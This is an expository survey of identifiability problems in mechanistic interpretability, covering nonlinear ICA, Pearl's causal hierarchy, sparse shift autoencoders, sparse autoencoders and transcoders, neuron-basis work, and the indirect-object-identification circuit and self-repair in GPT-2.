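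Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. The result applies to independent sources and data without structure in time, where each observation is a separate draw from the same distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a fuller treatment in 1999.

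Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) showed the consequence for machine learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Many researchers wanted "disentangled" representations, in which a change in one true factor, such as the position of an object in an image, changes only one number. They proved that if z consists of at least two independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions f leave the distribution of z unchanged, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. A method given only the images therefore cannot determine whether z or f(z) generated them. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

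This holds even if we know the exact distribution of the factors. In the linear case, knowing that the sources were coin flips ruled out the 45-degree rotation. But a nonlinear function can mix two uniformly distributed factors into two new ones that are also uniformly distributed.

Disentangling could still work in practice despite the theorem, because real data may have structure that a method happens to favour. Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods benefited from such structure by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models disentangled the factors, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without the true labels, which someone who needs the method will not have.

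### The causal hierarchy theorem

Even if we already know the right variables, recordings of them do not determine what happens under intervention. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result about Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. The paper represents a system as a structural causal model, which has random background factors and a function that computes each observed variable from those factors and other variables. The proof assumes little more than that the functions have an order in time, so that no variable causes itself.

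One of their examples uses two fair coin flips, u1 and u2, each 0 or 1. In the first model, a patient gets a treatment if u1 = 1 and recovers if u2 = 1, so treatment has no effect. In the second, a patient gets the treatment if the coins match and recovers if u1 = 1, but treatment would also cure anyone with u1 = 0 and u2 = 1. Those patients' coins don't match, so they are never treated and the cure never appears in the records. In both models, the records of treatment and recovery look like two independent coin flips. But if a doctor treats everyone, half recover in the first model and three quarters in the second. The hidden cure is like unit c in the small network, which stayed at zero.

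Experiments can leave questions about individuals unanswered. In a third model, patients with u2 = 1 recover only if treated, and patients with u2 = 0 recover only if untreated. Half of the patients recover whether everyone or no one is treated, just as in the first model. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first model, and would have lived without it in the third.

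The causal hierarchy theorem shows that such gaps are typical. For any causal model, there is another that matches all its observational data but implies different effects of interventions. For almost every model, there is also another that matches the results of all interventions but implies different counterfactuals. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

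Trained networks are not drawn this way, and a deterministic network is one of the exceptions, because rerunning the same input with a patch shows what would have happened in that run. There are no exceptions for the step from recordings to interventions. The theorem also concerns only what data can establish alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. Someone who knows part of the causal structure can often use data from one level to answer questions at the next, and someone who knows all the mechanisms can compute any answer.

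### Several environments and interventions

The impossibility results assume a particular kind of data, so different data can restore identification. In the example with two Gaussian sources, if the variance of s1 is 4 in a second batch of recordings, while s2 and the mixing are unchanged, the covariance of t1 and t2 becomes (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. They are then no longer independent, which rules out the rotation. If both variances rose to 4, the covariance would stay at zero and the second batch would not rule out the rotation.

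The same idea works for nonlinear mixtures. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that the sources are identifiable if their distributions differ enough across known segments of the data while the mixing function stays fixed. The sources must be independent within each segment, so each segment adds a constraint. Usually, each source can be recovered only up to some function of that source alone, and in the simplest models only its square can be recovered. If sentiment runs from −1 to 1, its square shows how strongly a writer feels but not whether they are pleased. Sources in time series can be recovered more precisely. If each source depends strongly enough on its own past, in a non-Gaussian way, the data determine it up to a function that preserves or reverses the order of its values.

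All these results require independent sources, but concepts often influence each other. Causal representation learning is the study of how to recover hidden variables together with the causal relations between them. Suppose z1 affects z2, with z2 = 0.8·z1 + e, where e is independent noise. The same data can then be described using z1 and e as the hidden variables, which are independent. But setting e to 0 leaves the part of z2 that comes from z1, while setting z2 to 0 removes its whole contribution to the data. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) proves that, in the linear case, observational data always allow such a solution with independent variables. In the worst case, recovering the true variables takes at least one intervention on each of them.

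One intervention per hidden variable can also be enough. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) proves this for linear models with non-Gaussian noise and perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from all its causes. The result holds even with more hidden variables than observed ones, though covariances alone are not sufficient in that case.

The theorems require interventions that each target a single hidden variable. A researcher can easily overwrite any activation in a neural network, but if activations mix concepts, overwriting one will probably change several concepts at once. To change only one concept, the researcher would need to know where it is represented, which is what they were trying to find out.

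### Pairs of texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts instead. They assume that the activations are a linear function of the concepts, h = A·c. Subtracting the activations of one text from those of another gives

h̃ − h = A·(c̃ − c)

so every concept that is the same in both texts drops out. Two descriptions of a pair of glasses might differ in colour and material but not in shape, for instance. Nobody has to say which concepts changed.

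The autoencoder learns an encoder r, which turns each difference into a short list of numbers, and a decoder q, which turns the list back into the difference. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero entries in the list below a limit β.

Accurate reconstruction alone determines the concept changes only up to an invertible linear remixing, so each learned steering vector could still move all the concepts at once. Even this result assumes that the concepts that vary move the activations in linearly independent directions, so there can be no more of them than activation dimensions, and that the observed changes span every combination of concepts.

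Sparsity removes the remaining ambiguity if the changes are varied enough. Suppose half the pairs differ only in sentiment and half only in topic. Describing the change in each pair takes one nonzero number in the true coordinates, but two in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. Setting β to 1 therefore allows only the true coordinates, up to order and scale.

In general, for every concept k, the pairs that keep k fixed must together include changes in all the other concepts. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. The concepts can be correlated, and each pair can differ in all concepts but one.

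### Concepts that always change together

This condition fails if sentiment and topic change together in every pair. Suppose first that the sizes of the two changes vary freely. Describing each pair then takes two nonzero numbers, both in the true coordinates and in almost all remixed ones. Sparsity therefore can't identify the true coordinates, and the equivalence class contains a very large number of "sentiment" directions that also shift the topic.

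The problem is worse when the hidden variables change in fixed proportion. Suppose every positive review in a dataset is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. Any difference between two reviews is then a multiple of (1, 1), where the first number is sentiment and the second is topic. A single coordinate reconstructs the data perfectly and is sparser than the true description, which has two variables. Steering along that coordinate turns a complaint about a restaurant into praise for a film, and nothing in the data shows how to get praise for the restaurant.

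Adding pairs in which only sentiment changes reveals the direction for sentiment, but the vector for topic can still contain any amount of sentiment without making the coordinates less sparse. Removing that ambiguity requires pairs in which the topic changes and the sentiment does not. A theorem like this is useful partly because researchers can use it to work out which texts they need before they trust a steering vector.

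### Sparse shift autoencoders on real activations

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and of a smaller model. They scored how well each learned coordinate correlated with a known concept, with 1 as a perfect match. On a small artificial dataset where each pair differed in only one of two correlated concepts, the method scored 0.90 on Gemma, while the best ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.58. A vector for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects.

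On more realistic data, the advantage nearly disappeared. The scores were 0.76 against 0.74 for truthfulness and 0.62 against 0.61 for refusal, where a linear probe trained with labels reached 0.90. The large gap comes from the dataset built to satisfy the theorem, so it supports the mathematics more than the method's use on ordinary text. In another test, giving the autoencoder more coordinates than there were varying concepts made steering more accurate, even though the match with the true concepts fell substantially.

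The experiments also don't fully match the theorem's assumptions. The theorem sets β to the true average number of changed concepts, which is unknown for real text, so Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues chose it by checking how well different training runs agreed. The theorem also requires changes to vary continuously, but many concepts are discrete. If two concepts both change by +1 or −1 in every pair, a 45-degree rotation makes one of the two coordinates zero each time, so the rotated coordinates look sparser than the true ones.

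### How much identification a task needs

Many tasks do not require separating every variable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest in their position paper on causality that the equivalence class should match the task.

| Equivalence class | What remains unknown | Task for which it may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Any invertible linear remixing of all the variables, plus a constant | Binary classification |
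| Blockwise | Remixing within groups of variables, but not between groups | Steering |
| Elementwise | The order of the variables, and the scale or another function of each one | Editing a single piece of knowledge |

Classification doesn't require separated variables, because a linear classifier can undo any invertible linear remixing. If h′ = M·h, the classifier w·h gives the same answers as (w·M⁻¹)·h′. Someone who wants to detect angry reviews can therefore use either s1 and s2 or t1 and t2. This guarantees that a good classifier exists, but not that training will find it. If all the angry reviews in the training data, and no others, are about restaurants, a restaurant detector fits the labels as well as an anger detector does, even when the variables are perfectly separated.

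Steering may only require knowing which group of directions belongs to a concept, as long as no other concept shares those directions. Politeness might occupy several directions, and a researcher who wants a more polite model may not care which part of politeness each one represents. The researcher would need to separate a country's capital from its language to change the model's belief about one without changing its belief about the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues propose these pairings but leave open which classes are sufficient in practice.

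Researchers can turn an affine result into a steering method if they have pairs of texts that differ in a single known concept. Each pair shows which combination of the learned directions changes that concept. Researchers need such a pair for every concept of interest, so steering requires the labels that the unsupervised method was meant to avoid.

### Whether language models satisfy the assumptions

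Ordinary ICA is a poor fit for language models because a layer probably represents far more concepts than it has activations, so the mixture cannot be inverted. Older theorems about sparse dictionaries allow for more concepts than activations, but they require the directions for different concepts to be nearly perpendicular. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues doubt that this holds for related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that sparse autoencoders generally recover the true features only if those features are extremely sparse, meaning that each is almost always absent.

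Taking differences avoids the problem only when few concepts vary. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that researchers could pair any two texts from an existing dataset. But the limit on the number of concepts applies to every concept that changes anywhere in the data, and in a broad collection of random pairs, nearly every concept changes in at least one pair. The assumption that few concepts vary seems reasonable for a few hundred prompts about occupations, but much less so for Wikipedia.

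Other guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check on real activations. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that its algorithm recovers all the true features, even when they outnumber the dimensions, if the data follow a particular statistical model. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) uses word order as its source of temporal structure. It confirms recovery on synthetic data, where the answer is known. On real language models it reports interpretable patterns, which are weaker evidence because a wrong decomposition can also look interpretable.

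There may be no true list of concepts to recover, so Joshi, Mueller and colleagues prefer to ask what a researcher can distinguish with the interactions available. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. On this view, whether a model separates sentiment from topic depends on which changes to the text or activations the researcher specifies.

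Having a network's weights solves part of the problem, because anyone can compute what happens when the activations move by (1, 0) or by (0.71, −0.71). The rotation doesn't change either result, but it leaves open which movement should be called "sentiment". A researcher can settle that by writing reviews that differ in sentiment but not in topic. This works for concepts that people already have words for and think to vary. A model may also use distinctions that nobody has named, and researchers wouldn't know which pairs of texts to write for those.

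## Sparse dictionaries fitted to a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers look for a model's concepts without naming them first. This small network learns to reconstruct the model's activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a fixed direction in the activation space. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas". Some hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the true units the model computes with.

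### The objective

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the method as two equations. From the activations x, an encoder computes how strongly each feature is active:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero and never lets one be negative. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

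x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S(f) that grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the K strongest features instead of using a penalty.

A low value of the objective shows that a few directions from this dictionary are enough to approximate each recorded activation. Another dictionary might do as well, and later layers might not use these directions. The objective also doesn't reward directions that people can understand, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Researchers label the features afterwards, and usually judge a label by how well it predicts where the feature is active in other text. A label can pass this test even if it describes something that only correlates with what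 the feature does.

The objective can even be lowest for the wrong dictionary. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose it uses six perpendicular directions, so that the activation for a blue square is blue + square, ignoring the constants b_enc and b_dec. A dictionary of those six directions needs two active features for each input, while a dictionary of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", needs only one. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so if S counts the active features, the objective is 2λ for the true dictionary and λ for the dictionary of combinations.

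Suppose the training data contain no blue triangles. The dictionary of combinations then has eight features and still scores λ on everything in the data. But no sum of those eight gives blue + triangle, because every feature that contains blue also contains a wrong shape, and strengths can't be negative, so no other feature can cancel that shape. The six-feature dictionary can represent a blue triangle. It also lets a researcher remove the colour and keep the shape, whereas switching off "blue square" removes both.

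Even the reconstruction can be worse than its score suggests. One common score divides the harm to the model's predictions from replacing its activations with the reconstruction by the harm from replacing them with zeros. Zeros do so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

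### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary. If features were the model's true units, a larger dictionary should add units that a smaller one had no room for and leave the rest unchanged. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted features by how closely their directions matched any direction in the smaller dictionary, using a cutoff chosen from early experiments. According to Lin and Liu's summary,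 about a third of the larger dictionary's features were missing from the smaller one. The exact share depends on the cutoff and on the pair of dictionaries.

Small dictionaries leave things out, which is a reason to use larger ones. But larger dictionaries also merge things that could be separate. Some of their features, much like "blue square", each resembled several features of a smaller dictionary. To split these features, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions. A feature for Einstein, for instance, separated into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

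The second autoencoder has the same kind of objective as the first, so its output is not necessarily the true list of the model's units either. The model might well use a single unit for Einstein when it completes a sentence about relativity. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique list of units exists, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task.

### Random networks

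A method that reveals what networks learn should give worse results on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the average and spread of the values in each trained weight matrix, some also kept the trained embeddings (the numbers that first represent each word), and others used the weights from before training.

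For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe each one from examples of text where it was active. The language model then saw other texts with some words marked, and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those words. In the largest model they tested, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks. The scores were near chance only in a further control, where every occurrence of a word got new random numbers as its embedding. In smaller models, the trained network scored noticeably higher than the random ones.

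A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on the word "lesson", and the description "the word lesson" will be correct. Heap and colleagues found that the features of random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. Features of the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues place such scores at Pearl's level of association, because they measure how well a description predicts a feature's activity, not whether the feature has any causal role.

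Trained and random networks can differ more on other data. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on chess games, in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The random-network control mainly undermines using a high average score as evidence of learned concepts without also reporting the score for a random network.

### Classifiers built on features

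In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether classifiers built on dictionary features cope better with unfamiliar data than probes on the raw activations, as they might if the features were the model's own concepts. Their tests on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks included conditions with few examples, with wrong labels, and with a distribution shift between training and testing. The feature-based classifiers did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results.

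Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result in March 2025. It trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts from other sources. Linear probes on the raw activations did very well. Classifiers limited to a few sparse autoencoder features could fit the training data but were clearly worse on the new prompts. The team afterwards gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others.

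These tests measure usefulness, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the features are real. A dictionary of genuine concepts could still lose to a probe if it lacked the concept the task required. But researchers expected better performance on unfamiliar data to be one of the main practical benefits of finding a model's true concepts, and neither team found such an improvement.

### Transcoders and replacement models

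A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network. A transcoder instead imitates a computation, usually that of an MLP, the small network within each layer. If x is what goes into the MLP and y is what comes out, the two methods minimise

sparse autoencoder: ‖y − W_dec·TopK(W_enc·y)‖²

transcoder: ‖y − W_out·TopK(W_in·x)‖²

The autoencoder takes y as input and produces a short description of it. The transcoder predicts y from x, so each of its features has an input direction, which determines when the feature is active, and an output direction, which the feature adds to the result.

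Replacing every MLP in a language model with a transcoder gives a replacement model, which is easier to trace because only a few features are active for each word. Anthropic (2025) describes first identifying features and then working out the circuits through which they interact. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the trace showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin".

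Strictly speaking, such a trace explains the replacement model. Šekrst and Geld note that researchers count a replacement as faithful if its outputs match the original's, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. For example, suppose an MLP adds the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), so that 3 and −3 both give 3. A replacement that computes x + 2·max(0, −x) has the same output for every x. It also contains the unit max(0, −x), with the same activation as in the original. But if we set that unit to 0 in both models when x = −3, the original outputs 0 and the replacement outputs −3.

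More data would not help here, because the two outputs agree on every possible input. Real transcoders only approximate the original, so their outputs can also differ from it on inputs unlike their training data.

### A model with known features

Nobody can compare a dictionary with the true features of an ordinary language model, because nobody knows what those features are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer model that allows this comparison and trained it to write simple children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the output at each word, so the output is a sum of eight known vectors.

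This restriction made the neurons much easier to describe. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 87% accuracy whether a new text would activate it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One neuron, for example, responds to the moral at the end of a story.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. For each neuron, they found the closest direction in the dictionary and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

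| | Reconstruction error (0 is perfect) | Average similarity to the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

A similarity of 0.465 corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees, and 0.709 to about 45 degrees. Random directions would score roughly 0.24, because among 8,192 of them in 256 dimensions, one is usually somewhat close to any given vector. The autoencoder therefore found directions related to the true vectors, but its small reconstruction error did not indicate how far off they were.

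This is unusually direct evidence because the autoencoder's main assumption was true by design. Each output was a sparse sum of vectors from a fixed dictionary, which the autoencoder could have learned. Part of the problem may be that its encoder has only one linear step to identify which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors went into the sum. The transcoder had an advantage because its form matched that of the MLP it was imitating, but it also did better in variants where the forms no longer matched, such as those with 4 or 16 active features.

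The same model provides a realistic example of two networks that produce similar outputs using different neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with an error of 0.078. Each neuron in the imitation combined about 150 of the original neurons. One combined neurons for body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated things. Someone who studied only the imitation would get a fair idea of what the original MLP does but would be badly mistaken about its mechanism.

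The model is tiny, and its neurons mostly represent simple things such as loud noises or hunger. Larger models may have features that are harder or easier to recover, and might not have a fixed list of features.

### Transcoders against the model's own neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a much simpler replacement for an MLP. The replacement keeps only the MLP's most active neurons for each word, typically about 50, and sets the others to zero. On the language model Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction without a correction was worse than always guessing the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct what the remaining neurons produced.

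With that correction, the model's next-word predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the MLP's output was still reconstructed less accurately. The same pattern appeared in other models. Some of a transcoder's features must therefore represent details of the activations that hardly affect the model's predictions. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction's training objective partly targeted the model's predictions, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction.

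Comparing Jacobians avoids that problem. An MLP's Jacobian describes how much each output would change after a tiny change to each input, so the comparison shows whether a transcoder reacts to small disturbances as the MLP does. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of it came from features whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron. The other features alone reached about 0.05. In late layers, the most active neurons did at least as well as the whole transcoder, even without the correction. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions in the same way.

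Features that match neurons are also the most likely to recur across training runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn mostly different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the comparison with pairs of transcoders, counting a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had one with similar input and output directions.

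| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Share of the dictionary | Recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 |

The dictionary grows about thirtyfold from the first row to the last, but the number of recurring features only slightly more than doubles. For this type of transcoder, many of the features that did not match a neuron also stayed close to their random starting directions, so their directions partly reflect the random initialization rather than the language model. In a second type, most active features had moved away from their starting directions, and many of the recurring features did not match any neuron, but nobody has worked out what those features represent.

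Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a feature or neuron that could detect the phrase. Neurons scored 0.988 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, but this did not mean that any neuron stood for the phrase, because the text that most strongly activated each chosen neuron almost never contained it. The chosen transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time.

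### The return to neurons

Researchers moved to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata objects in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that using a dictionary means training a second model and studying it instead of the original.

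Neurons can be identified without the rotation problem, which arose because rotated sources fit the data as well as the true ones. Inside an MLP, a function such as max(0, x) acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons before that step would change the output. The network's computation therefore fixes what the neurons are, and two researchers with the same model will always find the same ones. This does not apply to the running total h that passes from layer to layer, because no such function acts on its entries separately.

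Two posts on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in November 2026 reconsidered the old objections. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, which connects two topics that otherwise seem unrelated. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

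The post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a respectable result for a method that needs no training, but neurons have the same weakness in detection as dictionary features.

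Even the right units can be described incorrectly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe the neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. A more demanding test was to write new text that would activate the neuron, and some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments). This is better evidence because it tests a prediction outside the recorded data.

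Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in error to 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. Explanations built from neurons may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

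It is mostly unknown whether the descriptions hold for unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests trying them on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron is part of the network on all of these inputs, but the label "adds John" could be wrong on some of them.

### Dictionaries as a source of hypotheses

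Leask and colleagues say that dictionaries may still be useful tools, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. Researchers can use a large dictionary to form hypotheses about what a model might be doing, including things they would not have thought to look for, and then test those hypotheses by intervening on the model.

The researchers who traced the Dallas question suppressed the "Texas" feature in the original model and put one related to California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld consider this kind of test the best available standard, because the answer came from the original model and not from its replacement. If the replacement had misrepresented the computation, the predicted effect would probably not have appeared. They add that the features still came from the transcoder, and that testing every explanation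 this way takes too much work to do routinely.

The experiment supports the claim that something like "the state is Texas" affects the answer to this question. It doesn't show that the transcoder's "Texas" direction is the only one that would work, or that the model answers other questions about Texas in the same way. Testing those claims requires further interventions and other prompts, but not a complete and unique list of the model's features.

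Some of the people who were looking for such a list also no longer treat it as their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. Lindsey attributes the change mostly to the urgency of that work.

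Better constraints may still fix some of the problems with dictionaries. Sparse shift autoencoders use the differences between paired texts, and transcoders add information about what goes into the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the model's own weights as a constraint, starting each feature's input direction close to a neuron's instead of at random. Training reached the same loss faster, and 92% of the features ended up with an input direction similar to a neuron's, compared with 11% after a random start. The two dictionaries had very different features but fitted the MLP equally well, so their fit gives no reason to prefer either one.

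Dictionary features may sometimes be a better choice than neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer become active, and each also has other meanings. Transcoder features in that layer combined two to four neurons, and some stood only for "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that a dictionary can separate meanings that neurons mix, although they are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

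## A name-prediction circuit in GPT-2, tested on new prompts

Attention heads, like neurons, are parts of the model itself, so an explanation that refers to them doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes separately which positions in the text to read from, or attend to. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses 26 heads to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, predicts the right name to end a sentence. Researchers have since used this circuit as a standard test case for patching small subspaces, aligning algorithms with untrained models and predicting errors.

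Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next word before converting scores into probabilities, and a difference of d means odds of e^d to 1 in favor of the right name. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

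### Finding the repeated name

A simple algorithm solves the task. List the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found groups of heads that seem to carry out these steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Other heads do this in two stages. A previous-token head copies information about "John" onto the next word, "went", and an induction head then finds that copy.
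2. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read the record and alter what the name-mover heads look for, so that they attend less to "John".
3. The name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Two more heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to, possibly to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's activation with its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names, but lets the change reach only a chosen later part of the model. They first found the name movers, then the heads that steer the name movers' attention, and so on back to the names. They also tested the heads' supposed roles separately. For example, they calculated what each name mover would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was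 among the five top-scoring words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

To test the circuit as a whole, they knocked out all the other heads by mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over sentences with three different names. This keeps the sentence structure but removes the particular names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. Circuit researchers usually use "faithfulness" to mean a percentage like this, not the match between intermediate values that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require. The test left all the MLPs running, although the model can't do the task with every MLP after the first knocked out.

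### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers selected the eight strongest of these heads and called them backup name movers.

A small network shows how this can happen. It has two units, a = x and c = max(0, x − a), and its output is a + c. Normally a equals x, so c is 0 and a supplies the whole output. If we set a to 0 when x = 1, c becomes 1 and the output doesn't change. Ablating c alone doesn't change the output either, because c was already 0. Someone who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither affects the output.

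To measure what a contributes in a normal run, we have to set a to 0 while holding c at 0, and the output then falls to 0. Path patching similarly keeps the other heads from changing in response. An ordinary ablation lets them change, so it instead measures how well the model performs without a.

Later work found compensation well beyond this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a model recalls facts, knocking out one attention layer causes another to increase its effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several families of models as the models processed ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount it adds to the score of the correct next word, with the change in that score after the head was removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of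 the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated when the head was removed, but the amount of compensation varied widely from word to word. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. No fixed correction can therefore turn an ablation result into a measure of the head's importance.

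Possibly 30% of the effect comes from a step that only rescales the activations. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the running total by a number proportional to the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so everything that remains is larger after the division.

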